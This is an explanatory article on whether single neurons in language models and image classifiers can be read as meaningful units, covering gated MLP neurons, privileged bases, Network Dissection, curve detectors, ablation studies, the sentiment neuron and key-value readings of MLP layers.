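# Can individual neurons in language models be read as meaningful units?

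## What is a neuron in a language model, and what would it mean to read one?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and pass the lists through a stack of layers that each change them a little. Interpretability researchers try to find out what those numbers stand for. The neuron is an obvious place to start because it is a single number that the architecture sets apart from its neighbours. If each neuron stood for something a person could name, understanding a model would be slow but fairly straightforward. Researchers have argued for years over whether this is so, partly because people use "read" to mean several different things.

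### The MLP layer and the residual stream

For every token, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector learned for that token, and each layer adds to it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the update at layer i as r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i). The term a(i) comes from the attention block, which moves information between tokens, and m(i) comes from the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream with one stored vector per vocabulary item, and the resulting scores, called logits, determine the probabilities of the next token.

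The MLP block maps the residual vector to a wider vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and maps the result back to the original width. The neurons are the entries of the wider vector after the nonlinearity. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that appears often in this literature, the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates and each of the 32 MLP layers has 14,336 neurons, for a total of 458,752 neurons.

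In the simplest design, a neuron has one vector of input weights. The model multiplies the weights with the residual stream entry by entry and sums the products. The sum is large when the stream points the same way as the weights, zero when the two are perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposite ways. This is all researchers mean when they say a neuron "reads a direction". A nonlinear function turns the sum into the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its output vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because the context determines how much of this fixed vector is added and with which sign.

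### The gated neuron and its two poles

Current models mostly use a slightly more complicated neuron, one that reads two directions at once. *Prox* (2026), a paper on making language models cheaper to run, describes the variant called SwiGLU as the most widely adopted, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among its users. The activation of a SwiGLU neuron is

a = SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x)

where x is the residual stream (after a normalising step), "gate" and "up" are the neuron's two input weight vectors, and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). SiLU leaves a large positive number almost alone and shrinks a negative one to nearly nothing. Nearly, because it does dip below zero: its lowest value is about −0.28, when z is around −1.3. With w for the output vector, four cases cover the range of behaviour.

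| gate · x | up · x | SiLU(gate · x) | activation | added to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 | 5.7 w |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 | −5.7 w |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.3 | −0.3 w |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.3 | 0.3 w |

When the gate value is positive (the gate is "open"), the up value determines the sign of the activation, so the neuron can push the residual stream strongly in either of two opposite directions. An older neuron with the ReLU function, which replaces every negative number with zero, could push in only one direction. Researchers therefore often split a gated neuron into two poles, one for positive and one for negative activations, and treat each as a unit. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata counts poles when estimating how many units have one main job.

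Separating a neuron's positive and negative poles matters because each has its own input direction. When the gate value is large and positive, SiLU barely changes it, so the activation is close to the product of the gate and up values. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) use this to find the two directions. A large positive product needs a residual stream that points along both gate and up, and so along their sum, while a large negative product needs one that points along gate and against up, and so along their difference. They report that these two directions are roughly perpendicular. The poles can therefore respond to unrelated inputs, even though their outputs point in exactly opposite directions, +w and −w. Looking only at a neuron's largest positive activations misses what its negative pole responds to.

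Which pole is called "positive" is arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that flipping the signs of both the up vector and the output vector leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged. Doubling the up vector and halving the output vector also changes nothing, so two neurons that both have an activation of 5.7 do not necessarily push with the same strength.

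### Why neurons might be special directions

The activity of an MLP layer is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and we can describe that point in any number of coordinate systems. The neurons are one such system, called the neuron basis. Unless something distinguishes this basis from the others, there is no reason to expect a single neuron to be more meaningful than an arbitrary mixture of neurons.

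The neurons' coordinate system is special because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, two ReLU neurons turn inputs of (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the inputs are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. The layer's function therefore depends on which axes the nonlinearity acts along. Researchers call a coordinate system singled out in this way a privileged basis.

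The residual stream has no step of this kind. If one rotated the whole stream, and rotated every matrix that takes input from it or adds to it to match, the model would compute the same thing. The architecture therefore gives no reason to study a single residual-stream coordinate rather than a random direction. However, in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that some coordinates do stand out in trained models. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales its updates separately for each dimension. If they are right, this is a side effect of training, not of the architecture.

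Arora and colleagues found some evidence that the distinction matters. They looked in Llama 3.1 8B for the units responsible for subject–verb agreement (*the parents are*, *the parent is*). They needed about a hundred times fewer neurons than coordinates of the MLP layers' output, which is computed from the neurons' activations by one matrix multiplication. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference.

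A privileged basis allows features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. A feature here is a property of the input, or a step of computation, that the model represents. *Complete or Sparse* (2026), a theoretical paper on neural coding, gives conditions under which they would line up. If concepts are sparse, so that only a few are present at a time, and activations can't be negative, then the statistically best code aligns individual neurons with individual concepts. If there are too few neurons for the concepts, the best code spreads each concept over many neurons. A gated neuron violates the condition on negative values, although its positive and negative poles, each measured as a distance from zero, arguably satisfy it. The theorem doesn't determine how many concepts a language model needs to represent, so it can't settle which of the two cases applies.

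### Three things "meaning" can refer to

A claim that a neuron is about dogs, or about the word *again*, may refer to the text that makes the neuron fire, the vector it adds, or its role in some computation between the two. Studies of firing are the most common, according to *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting gated neurons. The usual method is to run the model over a large body of text and collect the passages that activate the neuron most strongly.

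Neurons are also classified by what makes them fire. A monosemantic neuron fires for inputs that share one meaning, while a polysemantic neuron fires for several kinds of input that appear unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes two polysemantic neurons, one in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A popular explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

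A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs can still add the same thing to the output each time. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows that it promotes the token *John* in both cases, because the program is John the Ripper. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w, and anyone who decoded +w would infer the opposite of its actual effect. For predicting how the neuron affects the model's next word, "adds *John*" is a better description than one that treats the apostle and the software separately, though it seems fair to object that they are two concepts that happen to share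 a spelling.

The reverse also happens. In the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron whose output vector closely matches *again*. Its two input vectors both correspond to "minus *again*". Over some 20 million tokens of text, the gate value was positive and the up value negative in 67.7% of cases, although one would expect such similar input vectors to give both values the same sign, and so a positive activation, most of the time. The strongest activations of that type came before adverbs such as *meanwhile* and *instead*. When both values were positive, there was no visible pattern, and the top two examples were the word *door* and the end of the word *volcanoes*. The strongest examples made sense in terms of the output only when both values were negative, on about 17% of tokens. They fell where *again* was a plausible next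 word, such as after *once*. The output vector was therefore easy to interpret, but most of the firing was not, and a list of top activations would never have shown the cases that fitted the output.

A neuron's role is harder to determine than when it fires or what it outputs. Suppose two neurons both fire when the residual stream suggests that the next word is *review*, but one adds to the *review* direction and the other subtracts from it. The passages that activate them most could be identical, and their output vectors could lie on the same line, yet the first strengthens the model's prediction and the second weakens it. Gerstner and Schütze call these enrichment and depletion neurons. They sorted the neurons of 12 models by the angle between input and output vectors and found that enrichment dominates in the early-middle layers, with a drift towards depletion later. *Neurons as an Interpretable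 Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) goes further by tracing which earlier parts of the model drive a neuron and which later parts use its output. It treats this as the primary question and the similarity of the firing texts as secondary, because responses that look unrelated may serve one computation.

Under any of the three senses, someone has to decide what counts as one thing. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates, more weakly, for other voyages and steam engines. This could be counted as one meaning with loose associations or as three meanings. Some of the neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word *boat*, which the tool had missed because it used only the preceding text. A percentage of "monosemantic neurons" depends on choices like these and on how weak an activation can be and still be counted.

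### What a reading has to get right

Descriptions of neurons are easy to produce, so they need testing. The most basic test is whether a description predicts when the neuron fires on text that wasn't used to write it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a typical procedure. A language model writes a description based on the passages that activate the neuron most. Using only that description, it then sorts 20 new passages into those that activate the neuron and those that don't, with ten of each. Guessing would score 0.5. This test is rather lenient, since a description as vague as "computer code" can separate passages that activate a coding neuron from ordinary prose. Tigges and colleagues add harder versions, in which a model uses the description to simulate the activation token by token, or to write new text that should activate the neuron.

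The reading should also cover weak activations. The ten active passages in *Sparse Transformer* lean towards strong activations by design, and lists of top examples lean much further. GLUScope shows 16 texts for each entry, out of 20 million tokens. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well one can tell a neuron's activating passages apart from others in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The scores dropped noticeably when they sampled from the whole range of activations instead of only the top. How much this matters depends on whether the model uses the weak activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that it mostly does not, and that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. That may well be right for the average neuron, but it shouldn't be assumed for each one. For the *again* neuron, the activations that made sense were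 comparatively small, at most 1.58, while the extremes were 3.48 and −5.12.

Prediction alone doesn't show whether the neuron does anything, so researchers also have to intervene. In ablation, they replace the neuron's activation with zero or, as Arora and colleagues do in their main experiments, with its average over a dataset. The average is often safer, because zero is an unusual value for some neurons and may disturb the model in ways unrelated to the neuron's function. In steering, they increase the activation or add the neuron's output vector directly. If a neuron adds *John*, ablating it should make *John* less likely in the prompts where it fires, and amplifying it should make *John* more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, so ablating one neuron may have little effect even if researchers have read it correctly.

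Finally, descriptions of neurons should predict better than descriptions of random directions in the same layer. A direction is a weighted mixture of neurons, so it also yields a number at every token. The passages in a large corpus where that number is highest will often have something in common, partly because text repeats itself and partly because people and language models are both good at finding themes. If descriptions of random directions predict as well as descriptions of neurons, their success is due to the corpus and the describer. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines. The comparison also bears on the privileged-basis argument. If the separate nonlinearity does encourage features to line up with neurons, neurons should do clearly better than random directions. A tie would be evidence that neurons are no better a place to look than anywhere else in the layer.

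## Why did image classifiers suggest that single units could be read?

The comparison between neurons and random directions goes back to image classifiers. Two groups made it four years apart and reached opposite conclusions. An image classifier takes a picture and assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list. The classifiers in this section are mostly convolutional networks, such as AlexNet and InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). Researchers usually trained them on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A unit in such a network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, which produces a grid of activations, called an activation map, showing where the unit fires.

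### The images that activate a unit most

The oldest method comes from neuroscience. Hubel and Wiesel found a neuron in a cat's visual cortex that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) compare that experiment with the search for a network unit's preferred images. As with text, the researcher collects the inputs that activate the unit most, in this case images. If φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations on image x, and e is a vector with a 1 in the chosen unit's place and zeros elsewhere, these images maximise φ(x) · e, which equals the unit's activation.

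Zeiler and Fergus made the method popular around 2013. For each of a unit's top images, they traced the unit's activation back through the layers to the pixels, which gave a rough picture of what in the photograph had activated it. The pictures showed edges and textures for early layers and parts of objects for later ones. They were somewhat ambiguous. Lee (2022), teaching the method in a university course, captioned a slide of fifth-layer pictures "Spiky things? Faces or wheels?"

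In 2012, Le and colleagues trained a network of about a billion weights on ten million unlabeled images from YouTube. They found one unit that fired for human faces and another that fired for cats' faces, though they had not designed or trained the network to detect either.

The images that activate a unit most strongly can suggest too narrow a reading of it. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a unit whose nine top images all showed human faces, although it also fired for the faces of a cat and a lion.

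### Random directions and Network Dissection

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, repeated the search with a random direction v in place of e, picking the images that maximise φ(x) · v. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They found similar results with AlexNet on photographs. They concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's whole space of activations, and not especially in single units.

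The evidence for this was thin. The paper shows rows of images for a few units and a few directions, and readers have to compare them by eye. Even if 60% of units and only 20% of random directions gave a coherent row, a few rows of each would look much the same.

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced the comparison by eye with a score. They built a data set called Broden by merging several image collections that people had already labelled, mostly pixel by pixel. It covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, and one pixel can have several labels, such as black, leg and cat. They then scored every unit against every concept.

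1. Run the network on all the images and find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its picture and mark the pixels above the threshold. Call the marked area M.
3. Compare M with L, the area that people labelled with the concept. The score is the intersection over union, IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|, with both sums taken over all images that have labels of the relevant category.
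4. Count the unit as a detector for the concept if its IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep the one with the highest score.

The threshold in the last step is low. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500, and the two areas share 100. The IoU is 100/2,400, or about 0.042, so the unit counts as a lamp detector even though nine-tenths of the pixels it marks aren't lamp. But a unit marks so little of the data set that it scores badly on a concept that fills most of the picture, even if every pixel it marks belongs to that concept. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not how the networks rank.

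Human raters also checked the labels. In AlexNet's fifth and last convolutional layer, raters agreed with earlier human descriptions for 194 of 256 units. Among those units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, probably because Broden has few words for what such units respond to.

Bau and colleagues compared networks by counting the concepts for which a layer had at least one detector. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained to recognise places had more detectors than those trained to recognise objects, perhaps because knowing which objects are present helps to identify a scene. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because it never received colour as input. Tripling the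 width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units produced many more detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts.

Bau and colleagues tested the claim of Szegedy and colleagues by applying a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognize places. Each new unit was a weighted mixture of all the old ones. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network still classifies every picture exactly as before. If meaningful directions were everywhere, the number of detected concepts should have stayed about the same, but it fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it less.

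This is good evidence that training lines some features up with neurons, because the rotated and unrotated layers hold the same information and the test didn't rely on people to judge whether a row of pictures had a theme. Gaps in Broden could hide meaningful units, but this is equally likely for neurons and rotated units. The result also helps explain the earlier one. A fifth of the count remained after rotation, so some random directions do match a concept, and a reader who sees a few of them would reasonably think that they look as meaningful as neurons.

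### Building an image for a unit

Photographs have another weakness as evidence, because the things in them occur together. If a unit's top images all show dogs on grass, the unit may be responding to the grass. Feature visualization avoids this problem by making an image from scratch. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, explains the procedure. It starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would change the unit's activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the activation, and repeats. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it helped raise the activation.

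In this simple form, the method mostly produces fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit strongly but never occur in photographs. Researchers therefore constrain the image by penalising fine detail, or by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly at every step to favour patterns that still activate the unit after these changes. They can also search only among images that a second, generative network can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures but makes it hard to tell what came from the unit and what came from the second network.

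A single optimised image can mislead in the same way as a short list of top photographs. The image optimised for one InceptionV1 unit had two eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimised several images at once, adding a term that rewarded differences between them. Some of these images had no eyes, and the unit responded mainly to the texture of fur. A photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture also activated it.

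### Curve detectors

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) built a research programme on findings of this kind. They had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, and made three claims that they called speculative. The first is that networks consist of understandable features, which correspond to directions and often to single neurons. The second is that the weights between features form circuits that people can read as algorithms. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

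Olah and colleagues' best-documented case was curve detectors, units in a fairly early layer of InceptionV1 that fire for curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Images optimised to activate these units show curves, as do the photographs that activate them most. Moderate activations mostly come from imperfect curves or curves at a slightly wrong angle. Olah and colleagues also drew artificial curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. The units fired only near the expected orientation and didn't fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. When they gradually rotated a photograph, one unit stopped firing and the unit for the next orientation started.

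They then checked the weights and found that a curve detector gets most of its input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. Each early detector connects to a later one through a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When both detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by weights that are negative or close to zero. The later unit therefore fires when short pieces of curve lie along an arc, each at the right angle. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc, so they suppress the later unit. The grids for other orientations look like rotated copies.

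The curve detectors' outgoing connections fit this interpretation too, since they lead to units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. Olah and colleagues also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their description of the algorithm, and the result behaved much like the trained units. Few interpretations of neurons have been tested this rigorously. A wrong description can still match the images that activate a unit most strongly, but weights based on it would probably not have worked.

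Olah and colleagues couldn't explain many of the smaller weights, and they couldn't rule out that the units also respond to a rare second kind of input. The grids also leave out a ReLU between the two layers. More importantly, curves are an easy case, because anyone can draw one, rotate it and measure the response. Several of the tests take much more effort for higher-level units such as dog-head detectors, although the weights were again informative. Separate groups of units detect left-facing and right-facing heads, each group suppresses the other, and a later unit fires for either.

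The evidence for universality was weaker, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet. In all four, they had also found a less obvious unit that fires where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other, as often happens at the edge of an object in focus. Both units detect low-level features, and it was not yet known whether units for dogs or cars would also recur across networks.

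### Neurons for people and ideas

The most abstract units came from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) described a neuron that fires for photographs of someone dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character, pictures of spiders, and images of the word "spider". Other neurons fire for a particular celebrity or emotion across photographs, drawings and text. Neuroscientists had earlier reported cells in the human brain that respond to one person in a similar way.

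The readings also predicted mistakes. One CLIP neuron fires for piggy banks and for strings of dollar signs, and when Goh and colleagues pasted dollar signs over a photograph of a poodle, the model labelled it a piggy bank. Whether neurons like these have one meaning depends on what the observer knows. Someone who had never heard of Spider-Man would probably call a neuron polysemantic if it fired for both spiders and a man in a red suit.

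### Does the network need its selective units?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether units that favour one class matter more to the network than others. They first gave each unit a selectivity score,

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on its favourite class and 1 elsewhere scores 0.5. Then they set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network became.

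Selective units were no more important than the rest. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network for small colour photographs it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. On ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even hurt performance, and that studying networks through them might be misleading.

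Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, got the same overall result, then examined each class separately. In a network that classifies places into 365 classes, removing a unit that fires for beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units each caused a drop of over 10 points in some class when removed. Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes always exaggerates the damage somewhat, but chance wouldn't explain why those classes matched what the units fired for.

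That seems to answer the main worry, since an average over hundreds of classes is a poor way to detect the loss of a unit that matters for only a few. The selectivity score also misses many readable units because, as Morcos and colleagues acknowledge, it measures selectivity for classes, not features. A curve detector, for example, should score close to zero, because nearly every class of photograph contains curves.

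*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises a different objection, that removing a unit from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. It may not have, since a network can evidently perform well with units that are harder to read. Both Morcos and colleagues and Bau and colleagues found that batch normalization, a common training technique that rescales each unit's activations, makes units less selective or less interpretable. In the places network of Bau and colleagues, it also raised accuracy slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%.

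### Can people use the pictures?

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reviews early experiments on whether images that show what a unit responds to help people predict its response to new images. Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people images that activated an InceptionV1 unit strongly and images that barely activated it, then asked which of two new images would activate it strongly. Real photographs helped more than the optimised images produced by feature visualization. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict how changes such as covering part of a photograph would affect a unit's response. Optimised images helped a little, but hardly more than photographs. This was disappointing because the main argument for feature visualization was that it separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely occurs alongside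 the cause.

Colin and colleagues used the Borowski task to compare neurons with learned directions. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorization to find ten directions that together account for the layer's activity on those images. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Across three experiments, which recruited 481 people in total, participants did better with the learned directions than with the neurons.

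| Network and task | Correct with neurons | Correct with learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The matched versions deal with a flaw in the original task. If a neuron's strongest images all show fish and its weakest all show dogs, people can choose the new fish image without knowing what about fish activates the neuron. So Colin and colleagues chose weak images from the same categories as the strong ones, though they think this only partly solved the problem.

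Guessing would give 50%, so people learned a good deal from the neurons' images and somewhat more from the learned directions' images. The experiments don't show how readable a full set of learned directions for a layer would be, because each direction came from one neuron's top images.

They also tested only the top of each neuron's activation range, drawing its strong images from the 150 that activated it most in a set of 50,000. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that a neuron's effect on an image classifier's output is spread fairly evenly over all inputs. Tigges and colleagues argue the opposite for language models. If the finding for image classifiers is right, someone could score perfectly on this task and still miss most of what the neuron does.

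### Principal components

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* that principal components describe AlexNet better than neurons do. The first principal component is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, the second is the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 42 components accounted for 80% of the variance, compared with 2,782 neurons. In most layers, removing the top components also reduced accuracy more than removing the neurons with the highest variance.

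The first comparison is less informative than it looks, because principal components are by definition the directions that capture the most variance, so no set of 42 neurons could have beaten them. Only the size of the gap is informative, since it shows that the neurons in this layer vary together a great deal and that anyone who reads them one at a time will find much of the same information repeated. The variance captured by the top components probably also explains part of the ablation result, since removing them removes more of the layer's activity.

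The user study is more independent evidence. Dey and colleagues showed 22 people two strips of images for each direction, one ordered along the direction and one shuffled, and asked which strip changed coherently from left to right. On average, people did better with principal components in every layer. But the test measures whether people can see a gradual change, and a direction can pass without representing any one thing. For example, a strip that ran from open landscapes to close-ups of animals would be easy to tell from a shuffled one.

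All of this is consistent with the rotation experiment, which also used AlexNet, because neurons can be much better than random directions and still be worse than directions fitted to the data.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known case against reading single neurons appears briefly in *Feature Visualization*. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised a varied set of images for unit 55 in InceptionV1's layer mixed4e, they got cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. They took such "strange mixtures of ideas" as a sign that neurons might not be the right units of meaning. An earlier paper, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), describes late-layer units that seemed to respond to a mixture of different images, including one whose optimised image combined a yellow dog with a bathtub.

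In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues described the same neuron as firing for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They argued that it wasn't responding to something cats and cars share, because the optimised images contained recognisable whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and nothing in between. Researchers reopened that question in 2026, but for years this neuron was the standard example of polysemanticity.

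Olah and colleagues thought such mixtures might be useful to the network. A slightly earlier layer has a neuron that fires for cars, with positive weights for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car signal is instead spread over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, so later layers can usually determine which is present, and the network needs one fewer neuron. Olah and colleagues called this superposition.

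Circuits are much harder to read when their neurons have several meanings. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Nobody can inspect that weight the way Olah and colleagues inspected the weights of the curve detectors.

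## What did the first readings of neurons in language models find?

Researchers were looking for readable units in language models by 2015, five years before *Zoom In*, using much the same method as for images. Most searched for striking examples instead of picking units at random, so their work is better evidence that readable units exist than that they are common.

### Cells that track quotation marks

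The earliest examples come from recurrent networks, which process text in order and carry a list of numbers from one character to the next. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained such networks to predict the next character of Tolstoy's *War and Peace* or of the Linux kernel's source code. They concentrated on a type called the LSTM (long short-term memory). Each of its memory cells holds one number, c, and updates it at every character:

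c(new) = f × c(old) + i × g

The values of f, i and g depend on the current character and the network's previous state. While f is 1 and i is 0, the cell keeps its number, so a single cell could in principle record that a quotation is still open.

Karpathy and colleagues coloured each character by the cell's value and found that trained networks contain some readable cells. One turned on inside quotation marks. Another started high on each new line and fell with every character until the line ended. In the Linux network, some cells turned on inside comments or in the parentheses after *if*, and one rose with the depth of indentation. Training traced errors back over only 100 characters, yet the quotation cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230. Karpathy and colleagues did not report how many cells were readable.

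### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a much larger LSTM, with 4,096 units, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. They trained it only to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, without labels for positive and negative reviews.

They then ran IMDB film reviews through the model and trained a simple classifier on the unit values at the end of each review. One unit stood out, and by applying a cut-off to its value alone, they sorted 92.30% of the reviews correctly into positive and negative, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the announcement of the work, describes the unit as containing "almost all of the sentiment signal".

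Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value at +1 or −1 while the model wrote new reviews. At +1 it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 "A waste of time and money." The negative reviews sometimes included positive sentences, possibly because the training data had over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. This was a fairly strong result for its time, since the same reading predicted both the unit's value on new text and the effect of changing it. However, the evidence for that effect was a page of samples, not a measurement.

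The sentiment neuron is a memory cell in an LSTM, not a neuron in an MLP layer. The privileged-basis argument still applies because the LSTM's gates act on each cell separately. Radford and colleagues suggested that this might encourage concepts to line up with single units.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested whether the sentiment signal was concentrated in one unit. They trained classifiers on the same model's units with and without that unit.

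| Units given to the classifier | IMDB reviews | Stanford Sentiment Treebank (short film reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 92.28% | 91.76% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 91.46% | 88.52% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.77% | 91.87% |

The sentiment neuron alone is nearly sufficient for classifying sentiment, and so are the other 4,095 units together. The model therefore holds much of the same information twice, and the neuron holds "almost all of the signal" only in the sense that it is enough for a good classifier. Donnelly and Roegiest also found that 100 units picked at random usually did better on the short reviews than the sentiment neuron. That result seems less damaging, since it compares a hundred numbers with one. Later work on sparse probing studies more systematically how few neurons a classifier needs. None of these classifiers shows which units the model uses when it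 generates text. The samples generated with the sentiment neuron held fixed are still more relevant evidence on that question.

In another test, they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every short review, and the accuracy of the classifier with all units fell from 91.8% to 52.2%. The units' values at the end of a review evidently depend heavily on its last words. This fits Radford and colleagues' description of the sentiment neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment, which is a narrower reading than "whether the review is positive".

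### MLP layers as key-value memories

Transformers later replaced recurrent networks in most language models, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read the neurons in their MLP layers. For the older, ungated design, and leaving out constant terms, they write the layer as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the layer's input at one token, f is the nonlinearity, and K and V are matrices with one row per neuron. If kᵢ and vᵢ are the rows for neuron i, this equals

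FF(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + …

An MLP layer works much like a key-value memory, which compares a query with a list of keys and returns a mixture of their values, weighted by how well each key matches. Each neuron's input weight vector is a key, its output vector is the value, and its activation is the weight given to that value. The activations don't have to add up to 1, as the weights in a standard neural memory do, so any number of neurons can be strongly active at once. Researchers still use this description, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

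The formula holds for any such layer, even one with random weights. The substantive claims are that the keys match recognisable patterns in text and that the values promote the tokens likely to follow those patterns.

To test the claim about keys, Geva and colleagues randomly picked ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each of the 160 neurons, they found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated it most. A graduate student then described the patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 and labeled each one "shallow", such as a shared last word, or "semantic", such as a shared topic.

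The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and an average of 3.6 per neuron. The patterns covered between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9. For example, one neuron's examples all ended in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common in higher layers, such as a layer-16 neuron whose examples were about television shows.

The patterns could overlap, so an average of 3.6 doesn't mean that a typical neuron had 3.6 unrelated meanings. Most of the examples for one layer-5 neuron ended in *press*, which was sometimes a verb in descriptions of video games and sometimes a noun for journalists. The student recorded two patterns, "ends with the word press" and "press/news related". Someone else might have counted one meaning, or separated the verb from the noun.

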